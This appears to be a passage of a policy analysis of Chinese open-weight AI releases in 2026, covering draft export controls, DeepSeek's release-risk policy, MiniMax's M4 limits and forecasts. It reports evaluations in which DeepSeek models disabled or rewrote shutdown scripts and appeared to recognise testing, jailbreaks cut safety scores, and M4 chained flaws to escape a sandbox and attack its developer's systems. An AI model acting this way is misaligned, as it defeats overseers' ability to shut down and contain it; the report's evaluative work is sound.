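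The bank can get the same file by either of the first two routes, but officials would examine only the one in which nobody else receives it. If MOFCOM delayed the private deal, the company could publish the weights and the bank could download them. Examining only the private deal makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands, but more sense as a way to stop one foreign company from gaining exclusive control of Chinese technology, as Meta would have done by buying Manus.

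The rule also gives companies a mild incentive to publish. A developer that wants foreign customers to run its model on their own machines would find an open release quicker and more predictable than applying for licences. But the developer would give up exclusive control of the model, so a company with a profitable closed flagship would probably choose the API.

This example is harder to apply to models with revenue-sharing licences, such as K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, because the ministry's explanation uses the Chinese word for open source, *kaiyuan*, without defining it. Officials and the press usually use that word for any model with downloadable weights, so these models would probably qualify. It is less certain whether the paid agreement with a large foreign host would need its own registration.

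### What companies and the state gained

Companies could reasonably call the draft a good result. In July, officials were discussing limits on open models and punishments for leaks. In October, they proposed the most lenient treatment for open models and left online services alone. The announcement omits the harsher ideas, but a catalogue of technologies would be an unusual place to create a new national security offence, and officials may still pursue those ideas by other means.

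Some evidence suggests that companies helped bring this about. The ministry says that it and the science ministry consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft. Yuyuan Tantian reports that work on the draft began in the first half of 2026. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told the outlet that the limits for some AI technologies had kept changing since the first version a few months earlier. They said the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

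This is the closest thing on record to the bargaining that fragmented authoritarianism predicts, and the theory should work best for exports. But nobody outside the process can compare the published draft with the first version. The lawyers said officials adjusted the limits to keep up with the industry. That could mean officials conceded to companies, or just that models had grown and a threshold set in spring was out of date by autumn. The account also comes from state media, which wanted to show that the ministry had listened.

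MOFCOM may have given up nothing by making some of the concessions. Export controls often exclude published information, as the withdrawn American rule did, because officials cannot sensibly license what anyone can already download. The exclusion for existing open models is therefore poor evidence of lobbying. The automatic licence for future releases is better evidence, because officials can still stop a model before its weights are released, but they proposed not to do so in ordinary cases.

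Registration gives MOFCOM advance notice of the models a company intends to send abroad, which the state did not have when Moonshot released K3. MiniMax, for example, registered models it had not yet released. MOFCOM could use this notice to ask questions, consult the security ministries or persuade a company to wait. It would not need a formal power to refuse registration to do so, because Chinese companies depend heavily on official goodwill.

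The final catalogue would give officials the power to refuse permission. An automatic licence is easy to get, but once the largest models are on the restricted list, officials could subject every release to review just by withdrawing the automatic procedure. They could also move a technology from the restricted to the prohibited class. The ministry has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It spoke of removing outdated items, but it could use the same procedure to add new ones. Under the catalogue, companies would be bargaining over exceptions to a rule, which is a weaker position than having no rule.

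The draft also counts against the idea that Beijing tolerates open weights because its controls on services are enough. Officials moved to list the models themselves without any known disaster involving a Chinese open model. The idea still holds for censorship, since the new controls are meant to stop technology from being lost to foreigners rather than to police political speech at home, but the state's interest in weights now extends beyond censorship.

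### The case for a central strategy

The draft can also be read as part of a plan by the leadership, in which Beijing wants foreigners to build on Chinese models but wants to keep the means of making them. It would let finished weights go to everyone while keeping chip designs, the technology for running huge clusters and models trained on sensitive data in China. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted by Global Times, said the catalogue could prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. A free download spreads Chinese technology to everyone, so no single foreign buyer can take the best part for itself.

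Other details fit this reading. The ministry promised to make exports easier when members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced in Shanghai in July, need the technology for joint training or shared rules. Yuyuan Tantian describes technology export control as a national capability that lets China cut off dangerous transfers and help shape international rules. The Ministry of Commerce notes that the two ministries published the draft "upon approval", without naming who approved it. The phrase is common in Chinese official documents, but it means that someone above the ministries agreed.

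This view is hard to reconcile with the timing. Work on the draft began before Xi's speech, and if the leaders had already decided to protect open release, it is odd that MOFCOM spent the early summer discussing limits on it. A strategy to spread Chinese models would probably also reward companies for publishing them. The draft offers a faster licence, but this only reduces a burden that the draft itself creates, and ByteDance remains free to keep Doubao closed and sell it worldwide.

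Both readings could be right about different parts of the text. The leadership probably settled the general aims, which were to keep exporting AI and to prevent another Manus. It is much less likely to have chosen 60 agents or 200 tools as a threshold, or to have decided how to treat a company's own cloud in Singapore. Companies had knowledge about these details that officials lacked, and Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei say these parts of the text kept changing.

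### After the comment period

The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, and earlier revisions have been slow. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes battery technologies that MOFCOM had first proposed adding that January. At a similar pace, the final AI catalogue would appear in spring 2027.

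Official praise for open models continued after the deadline. On 21 November the Party newspaper, 人民日报, published *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), which opens with Moonshot's publication of the K3.1 Pro weights. It explains to general readers that anyone can download and adapt such a model, that companies can still earn money from it, and that developing countries can get advanced technology cheaply. It also cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. The article does not discuss the export controls. Its praise suggests that the leadership was not about to drop the easy route for open release, but newspapers have praised policies shortly before officials changed them.

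Lawyers and companies were mainly waiting for instructions. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that they wanted to know whether clearer operating guidance would follow. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register and decide for themselves which public ranking counts and whether a revenue-sharing licence is open source. They also don't know how long an automatic licence will take when a release worries another ministry.

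## DeepSeek's and MiniMax's own limits on release

While companies waited for MOFCOM's final catalogue, two of them restricted their own releases. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models. The same day MiniMax launched M4, its most capable model so far, but delayed releasing the weights and weakened the model's hacking abilities in the version it sells. No published rule required either company to do this.

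### How DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Its policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website may still not be approved for download.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means large-scale persuasion or deception. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

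According to the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, DeepSeek's testers ask three questions in order about each risk: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because, as 刘 explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. For a downloadable model, the testers can't count the filters on DeepSeek's servers as safeguards, so they test every candidate for open release without those filters in all four areas.

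DeepSeek then compares the model with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with leading closed models, which companies offer through controlled services such as APIs. The comparison determines the model's level, from L1 to L3, in each area. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out the levels in English.

| Level in one risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
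|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, a written internal record of it, and approval by the ethics committee |

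A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework therefore helped DeepSeek define unacceptable outcomes. DeepSeek uses the comparison with rival models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs.

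DeepSeek's analysts must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why. They also record how much the release adds to existing danger, by itself and cumulatively. Safeguards that still work after a download, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, take priority.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技.

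### A model that is dangerous in one area

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unusually good at hacking but otherwise unremarkable. The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model, without guardrails | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
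| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 30 | L1 |

DeepSeek's policy doesn't allow averaging a model's scores across areas. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company classifies each area separately. The new model's L3 in cyberattacks therefore blocks its release unless DeepSeek can document a safety margin, even though its average of about 49, slightly below the strongest open model's 51, would suggest that it was safe to publish.

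Suppose the red line is a model that lets an unskilled person break into a well-defended hospital network. In testing, the model often gets into weakly defended networks but fails in all 50 attempts against well-defended ones. Those 50 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a gang that attacked a hundred well-defended hospitals at that rate would get into about six. The committee would have to decide whether to ask for more tests, accept the result or refuse release.

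If the committee refused, DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API with filters and account monitoring, as long as the hosted version passed its own assessment. DeepSeek could also retrain the model with less material on hacking. If the cyber score then fell to 65, the model would be at L2. DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but it would no longer have to document a margin.

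### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which shows why guardrails are so important to the policy. The assessment covers DeepSeek's four risks, with chemistry and biology counted separately. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings.

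The testers used the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails. They compared it with its predecessor from April and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They found its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

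The earlier figures for rewritten shutdown scripts, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, come from this evaluation. Concordia AI urges caution about them because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

The results on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, are probably more important for open release. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. A downloaded copy lacks those guardrails, and its user can also retrain it. Retraining is a harsher test than removing the guardrails, and testers cannot run it through an API alone.

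Another Beijing safety group, Fangcun AI, had found something similar in October. Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, reports that a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when the testers only warned it that a shutdown was coming. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2% and 2.56%. Explicit instructions therefore prevented most of the behaviour, but whoever runs a downloaded model chooses its instructions.

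Under DeepSeek's new policy, Concordia AI's findings would put V4 Pro 0813 at L1 in all four areas, because stronger open models already existed in each. Its tendency to resist shutdown would not raise its level, since the levels are based on comparing models' abilities. The model could still fail the ordinary safety assessment, which also considers tendencies, but its release would not automatically go to the ethics committee.

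### What MiniMax found in M4

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models in most of the tasks the company tested.

MiniMax also found worrying abilities in M4 during training and testing. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a Global Times report, lists three. M4 could break modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It could find and repair serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It could also combine several flaws to escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment), take greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its internal defences as a result.

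MiniMax's head of AI safety told the South China Morning Post that M4 had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). This does not mean that M4 can decrypt bank messages. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MIM, an internal MiniMax model, broke schemes from research competitions and solved 55 previously unsolved instances, out of 94, in a public challenge on the McEliece encryption system. MiniMax stressed that these were not mainstream standards such as AES or RSA. It is unclear how closely M4 and MIM are related.

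MiniMax restricts access to these abilities according to who the user is:

- The public can use M4 through the API and subscriptions, with some cyber abilities reduced.
- Approved security research institutions can get a separate "cyber edition" with the full abilities. The Global Times report describes them as compliant domestic institutions, which would exclude foreign ones.
- Qualified researchers can ask by email to use MIM, but MiniMax offers no weights or API for it.

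Nobody outside MiniMax has the M4 weights yet. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), the company has promised to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. It will presumably publish the weakened version, but that may not offer much protection. An outsider could try to train the missing abilities back in, and Moonshot's similar attempt to weaken K3.1 Pro removed only some of that model's skill at exploiting software flaws.

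### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

The Global Times report adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, without describing them. Moonshot's and Alibaba's changes to their latest models are on record, but Tencent's restrictions are not, so the report's mention of Tencent is weak evidence that the company has changed anything important.

| Company | Known limit | Weights in early December 2026 |
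|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Risk levels and committee approval for future releases | Earlier models remain public |
| MiniMax | Weaker cyber abilities in the public M4; full edition for approved institutions | Delayed until after safety tests |
| Moonshot | Cyber-related material removed from K3.1 Pro's training | Published in November |
| Alibaba | Training data for cyberattacks removed from Qwen4-Max; training to refuse dangerous requests | Closed, probably to protect revenue |
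| Tencent | Details unknown | No known change |

DeepSeek is the only one of the five firms known to have announced in advance which results would stop it from releasing weights. MiniMax made a decision about M4, but its only procedure is a promise to test before publishing. Moonshot and Alibaba changed particular models, which doesn't commit them to anything when they train the next one.

### How much DeepSeek's policy can prevent

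DeepSeek has no fixed limit for deciding when a release is too dangerous. It relies on the judgement of experts, most of whom work for the company. The committee that decides includes the people who run DeepSeek and sell its products, and they could convince themselves that there is a safety margin where an outsider would see none.

But fixed limits such as MOFCOM's proposed thresholds don't account for how much harm a model can do, which DeepSeek's committee can consider. The policy also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to hide a bad result.

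DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its complete analyses of safety margins, so outsiders won't be able to fully check the most important decisions and may be unable to tell a narrow margin from a wide one. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how close a model came to a red line could help someone push it over. But that doesn't justify withholding the analyses from everyone, since an independent evaluator could read them in confidence.

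DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and explain why it decided to publish. Researchers can then download the weights and try to reproduce those results, which they cannot do as thoroughly with a closed model. If they find that DeepSeek was wrong, the company will be somewhat embarrassed, but the weights will already be public.

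More subtly, the reference models let one careless competitor loosen DeepSeek's rules. Suppose the hacking model in the example stays on DeepSeek's servers for six months. By then, a rival has published an open model that scores 85 in cyberattacks, and the best closed model scores 95. DeepSeek's model still scores 82 and is as dangerous as before, but it has dropped from L3 to L1, so DeepSeek could now publish it without asking the ethics committee.

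DeepSeek's approach makes sense for judging what a single release adds. When criminals can already download a stronger hacking model, withholding a weaker one protects few people and denies defenders a useful tool. But several companies could each release a slightly stronger model than the last and argue that theirs added little. DeepSeek's analysts are supposed to count cumulative effects for this reason, but nothing requires them to do a full red-line analysis at L1.

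The references could also make the policy stricter. 刘 reports that OpenAI has paused some internal training to meet safety standards and that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January. If American companies release stronger models more slowly while DeepSeek keeps improving, DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner. Its open releases would then be harder to approve, even though nobody had negotiated that with China.

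No regulator or court enforces any of this. DeepSeek can rewrite the policy whenever Liang Wenfeng wants. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will first face that conflict when it has an L3 model that its customers want to download.

### Why the companies acted

Safety was probably a real motive for both companies. DeepSeek paid for an independent evaluation before it announced the policy and let Concordia AI publish embarrassing results. MiniMax's own model had attacked the company's infrastructure, which would worry most managers. MiniMax also gave up some of the attention that an immediate open release would have brought.

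An earlier release makes MiniMax's concern about encryption seem less straightforward. On 20 November, two weeks before it restricted M4, the company published MIM's attacks on experimental encryption schemes, along with code (TechNode, *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code*, 2026). The two decisions can be consistent, because cryptographers routinely publish attacks on experimental designs so that nobody adopts them, while a model that finds new attacks poses a danger that a single finished attack does not. But both announcements also advertised how capable MiniMax's models were, and a company can benefit from saying that its product is almost too powerful to release.

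Commercial caution would explain MiniMax's limits better than DeepSeek's. While the weights are unavailable, every customer who wants M4 has to buy it from MiniMax, at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. A delay of a few weeks would protect MiniMax from competing hosts only briefly. If the delay lasted many months with no published safety finding, the commercial explanation would be much more convincing.

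DeepSeek published a safety policy that leaves most of its models open and will embarrass it if it breaks the rules. It could have closed a model for commercial reasons without such a policy, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The policy may still help DeepSeek's business. Foreign companies that must assess risk under the European Union's AI Act will find a documented evaluation useful, although they may still need to test the weights themselves. Investors in DeepSeek's planned share listing may also prefer a company that can explain why it released a dangerous technology.

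Both companies had reason to try to influence the state's rules. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. DeepSeek published its policy 18 days after comments closed on the draft export controls, while officials were still working on the final text. The policy offers them a way to separate models by the harm they could do, which the draft lacks. Like the outsiders in Mertha's case studies, DeepSeek may have hoped to give a sympathetic agency an argument, in this case that companies can manage the danger without a ban.

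The timing is the main evidence for that, and it is weak. DeepSeek would have needed weeks or months to prepare the policy and commission the evaluation, so the company may have started before the draft appeared. The evidence would be stronger if a regulator adopted DeepSeek's levels, or if the company cited them in a submission arguing against stricter rules.

Officials could also have asked for the limits privately, since export registration had given MOFCOM an opportunity to raise concerns with both companies. MiniMax's choice of domestic institutions for the cyber edition also fits the state's interest in keeping sensitive technology in China. But it could equally be the company's own precaution, since the draft would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

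Public statements by officials and state media give little support to this explanation. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the October registrations, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said AI companies could carry on with business "as usual". On 8 December the Global Times quoted an academic who praised the new limits as "self-initiated". State media would probably have used the same word if a ministry had quietly requested the limits, so the praise shows official approval but not who had the idea.

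Moonshot published a powerful model after changing its training, MiniMax delayed one, and DeepSeek wrote a general procedure. These responses should look more alike if an official had given all three companies the same instruction. A vague warning to be careful could explain the variety. The companies could also have watched the same American models get better at hacking and reached their own conclusions. This second explanation requires no hidden instruction, and it fits what DeepSeek and MiniMax learned from their own tests.

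## What the cases have in common, and forecasts of future releases

Companies started four of the six cases by deciding how to release a model. Ministries started the other two by drafting rules.

| Case | Who moved first | Instrument | What firms gained | What the state gained | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI rules | CAC | Binding rules and filing | Lower costs and less liability | Control over public chatbots | Bureaucratic bargaining |
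| DeepSeek and Zhipu, 2024–2025 | DeepSeek | MIT licence | Users, fame and recruits | Prestige abroad | Commercial choice |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | The companies | API-only flagships, revenue-sharing licences | Cloud and app revenue | Flagships that regulators can still reach | Commercial choice |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot | Upload to Hugging Face | Attention and extra hosting capacity | A showpiece around Xi's speech | Commercial choice that the state tolerated |
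| Draft export controls, October 2026 | MOFCOM | Export catalogue and registration | Automatic licences for open releases | Advance notice, and later a power to refuse | Bargaining within aims set at the top |
| DeepSeek's and MiniMax's limits, December 2026 | The companies | Internal review, delay, a weaker public version | Control over their own risks | Less danger without a new rule | Commercial choice, with safety as a motive |

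Bargaining fits the cases that ministries started, and commercial choice fits the rest. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the explanations differ partly in who they expect to act first. The column on the state's gains is more useful because it shows that the state gained something in every case, including the four it did not start. Its gains are therefore poor evidence that it planned the releases.

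### Where bargaining explains more

Bargaining helps explain what the rules contain. In 2023 officials gave way on costs and liability but not on political speech. In 2026 they made publication easy but kept the power to stop a private sale to one foreign buyer. Companies' commercial motives can't explain why MOFCOM would treat a public upload more leniently than a private installation.

MOFCOM's change of position between July and October 2026 is the best evidence. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that the options under discussion in early July went as far as barring public release. Companies' objections may have changed officials' minds, but so may Xi's speech on 17 July. A leaked draft from before the speech that already contained the automatic licence would show that the speech did not cause it.

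Bargaining is much less useful for predicting what a particular company will do. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot dealt with the same ministries in 2026 but made different choices, and their businesses are a better predictor of those choices. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, notes that Tencent's flagship Hunyuan models and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 were closed as well. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, all large internet companies with cloud businesses, were then keeping their strongest models closed, while most of the leading start-ups published theirs.

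Luong gives the most developed version of the central strategy explanation, which relies on two loops. In the digital loop, developers around the world download Chinese models, improve them and attract more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories and logistics companies use the models and produce data that makes later ones better. The physical loop gives Beijing a good reason to want cheap models in every factory, but it does not require anyone to publish weights abroad, because a factory in Shenzhen would produce the same data with a closed Qwen model. Luong also wrote in March 2026 that China had gone "all in" on open source, although Alibaba had already kept several flagship models closed by then.

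Central strategy and commercial choice explain the official welcome for K3 about equally well, since Moonshot wanted the release and the leadership had reason to be pleased with it. Confidence in existing controls explains why the 2023 rules did not address downloadable weights, but not why MOFCOM proposed to list the models three years later.

Each explanation therefore covers a different decision. A company decides whether it wants to publish a model and whether the model is safe enough, and then the state decides whether to interfere. A forecast should estimate these decisions separately, which most earlier forecasts did not do.

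### Forecasts from 2025 and early 2026

Since R1 made Chinese open releases famous, people have predicted that they would end. In early 2025 ChinaTalk doubted that officials would accept a downloadable model that let one person shut off a city's lights. That April, a commentary excerpted in OODA Loop's *China’s love of open source AI may shut down fast* questioned how long the free models would keep coming.

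A year later, ChinaTalk argued that the retreat from open weights had begun. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Zhipu was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk attributed this to money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It expected that even a brilliant new DeepSeek model would not change the other companies' finances.

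Other writers expected open release to last. In late summer 2025, *On China's open source AI trajectory*, an article in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, said it was safe to assume that state support would continue. It expected Chinese open models to extend their lead over American ones in 2026. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, published in February 2026, expected open source to remain Chinese developers' main approach for the near future. Thorbecke (2026), in *Why China Can't Quit 'Open' AI*, a column of 16 April, predicted a mix of open and closed models. In the version reprinted by Taipei Times (2026), she said DeepSeek's next release would be the real test.

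Two forecasts gave dates. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, which tracks global risks, estimated when an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would arrive. Their average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

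| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, early 2025: Beijing won't accept open models that one person could use to black out a city | No Chinese open model is known to be that dangerous | Untested |
| OODA Loop, April 2025: open release may end fast | Releases had continued for 20 months | Wrong |
| Interconnects, 2025: Chinese open models will pull further ahead of American ones | Seven of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter were Chinese, up from none a year earlier | Right on adoption |
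| Hugging Face, February 2026: open source stays the main approach | Start-ups published their flagships, while large platforms mostly did not | Mostly right |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026: companies are closing their best models to earn money | Alibaba closed most of its flagships, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing | Right about Alibaba, wrong about start-ups |
| Thorbecke, April 2026: a mixture, with DeepSeek as the test | DeepSeek published V4 eight days later | Right |
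| Sentinel, April 2026: an open Mythos-level model around 15 December | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in early November | Close, judging by cyber ability |
| Interconnects, mid-2026: funding trouble from late 2026 | DeepSeek raised about 157 billion yuan in two rounds | Wrong about DeepSeek, too early for the rest |

The forecasts of continued openness did better, but they were easier to get right, since assuming that nothing will change usually works over a few months. A forecaster who assumed that each start-up would repeat its last decision would have been right nearly every time. The same rule works badly for Alibaba. It is right for three of the five flagships after Qwen3-Max, while always guessing "closed" is right for four.

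ChinaTalk was right about Alibaba's motives but applied them to companies with different businesses. Own Your Mind, a podcast on AI, notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April and DeepSeek published V4 four days later, both within weeks of ChinaTalk's article. ChinaTalk also said it would be very surprised if the state spent the billions needed to subsidise open models. State investors have since put roughly 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second financing, though they were buying shares, not paying the company to stay open.

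Founders' statements have also been poor predictors of what their companies release. Robin Li of Baidu called open source "a kind of IQ tax", according to ChinaTalk, then published the weights of Ernie 4.5 and later kept Ernie 5.0 closed. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin also reversed his position within about 16 months. Liang Wenfeng has kept his promise so far, but his company's new policy allows exceptions.

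Several predictions were too vague to be proven wrong. Alex He wrote in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* in August 2026 that China would probably stay committed to open models "for now". Webster is wary of forecasting at all. He compares waiting for a clampdown to the years American scholars spent asking why a richer China had not become a democracy.

Kotasthane and colleagues were more specific in August. They expected Beijing to begin restricting releases gradually around late 2028, after three conditions had developed roughly in sequence:

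- The industry has shrunk to five to eight large developers, few enough for Beijing to coordinate.
- Foreign users depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would stay if free downloads stopped.
- Other countries publish enough good open models that another Chinese one adds little.

Kotasthane and colleagues also described the likely forms of restriction, including a delay between the hosted model and its weights, a licence for models above some size or capability, weights that lack certain abilities, and better access for friendly countries. Within four months, MOFCOM had proposed size thresholds, and MiniMax had delayed the weights of M4 and weakened the version it sells. They described the forms well but may have put the date about two years too late. Their date could still be right for compulsory limits on publication, because MiniMax acted on its own and MOFCOM's draft would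 approve open releases automatically.

They were less accurate about the three conditions. By their own account, only one, the shrinking of the industry, was well under way in August, yet MOFCOM was already working on its draft. One of MOFCOM's main worries was that a foreign company would buy Chinese technology outright, as Meta had tried to do with Manus, and none of the three conditions covers that danger.

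### Three questions about the next flagship

So that people can check them, the forecasts here are about whether a company puts the weights of its best general model online within three months of launching it. A release still counts if its licence charges large hosts. MiniMax's M4 would count if its weights appeared by 3 March 2027.

The chance of that event is the product of three others:

P(open release) = P(the company wants it) × P(the model passes the company's own review, if the company wants to publish) × P(the state does not block it, if the company wants to publish and the model passes)

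The "if" clauses matter because the three chances are related. Suppose a company trains ten models, wants to sell the three that are exceptionally powerful, and wants to publish the other seven. Its reviewers would have stopped the same three. Multiplying the 70% of models the company wants to publish by the 70% that would pass review gives 49%, but the company publishes 70% because every model it wants to publish also passes.

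All the percentages in this table are illustrative. The lower rows show what would happen if one of the three chances rose to 100% and the other two stayed the same.

| | Start-up | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to publish | 90% | 30% |
| The model passes its review | 80% | 90% |
| The state does not block it | 85% | 85% |
| **Chance of open release** | **61%** | **23%** |
| If the company certainly wanted to publish | 68% | 77% |
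| If the model certainly passed review | 77% | 26% |
| If the state certainly did not block it | 72% | 27% |

For the cloud provider, the company's own wishes matter far more than the other factors. A promise from Beijing never to interfere would add only four points to the forecast. For the start-up, the three factors matter about equally, though the safety review matters slightly more because its probability is the lowest. News about regulation should therefore change a forecast for Moonshot or DeepSeek much more than one for Alibaba.

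Alibaba published one of its six flagships between September 2025 and November 2026. A standard correction for small samples adds one success and one failure, giving two out of eight, or 25%, which is close to the 23% in the table. The start-ups' record would support a figure well above 61%, but nearly all of it predates DeepSeek's release policy and MOFCOM's proposed thresholds, and no company has yet announced how it handled a model at DeepSeek's highest risk level. The 80% for review is therefore mostly a guess.

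Nobody has reported officials stopping a finished model from going online, but they could have done so privately, so the 85% may be too high.

The chance that Chinese open release will stop altogether depends on whether the same events affect all the companies. For four start-ups that each have the chances in the table, the chance that none publishes would be about 2% if their decisions were independent. But a government ban would probably apply to all four. If the state blocks either all of them or none, the chance that none publishes is about 16%, nearly all of it from a ban. Multiplying the companies' separate chances would therefore make a complete stop look about seven times less likely than it is.

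### What would change the chances

Investors' demand for revenue mostly affects whether a company wants to publish its weights. Zhipu and MiniMax have gone public, which Thorbecke expected to increase the pressure on them. DeepSeek plans to go public in 2027. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor revealed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An investor might see a user like Cursor as proof of Moonshot's reach, or as a customer that should be paying more.

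Going public does not necessarily stop a firm from releasing open weights, since Zhipu published GLM-5.2 months after its listing. Licence fees could encourage open release. If they raised the willingness to publish of the cloud provider in the table from 30% to 60%, its chance of open release would rise from 23% to 46%.

A smaller gap to American models would lower all three chances. A company close to the frontier can sell its model without releasing the weights. Its reviewers will find the model harder to approve, especially at DeepSeek, which compares its models with the best closed ones. Officials will have more technology to protect and more reason to fear misuse. If each of the start-up's three chances fell by 15 percentage points, its chance of open release would fall from 61% to 34%.

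According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, many had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to reach the level of Mythos, until K3 made the gap look much smaller. Moonshot still published the stronger K3.1 Pro, so a smaller gap makes open releases less likely but does not end them at a fixed point.

Kotasthane and colleagues add that Beijing's interest in blocking a model's release depends on how quickly others could replace the model. If foreign developers could match it within months, users would switch and China would lose them without gaining anything. If it took them 12 to 18 months, Beijing could trade access for favours. They note that China never restricted exports of solar panels despite dominating the market, because it profited only when people abroad installed them.

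A serious incident of the kind Webster describes would mainly affect the review and the state's decision. The effect would be largest if someone had used downloaded Chinese weights, because officials would be under pressure to act immediately. The 2020–2022 technology crackdown shows how quickly many agencies can act together against an industry.

The final export catalogue affects the state's decision most directly. If it keeps the automatic licence, the 85% chance that the state allows publication should rise a little, because companies will know the rules. If it instead requires an ordinary licence for models above the thresholds, and that chance falls to 40%, the start-up's chance of open release would fall from 61% to 29%, and the cloud provider's from 23% to 11%.

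### The American rule on remote use of chips

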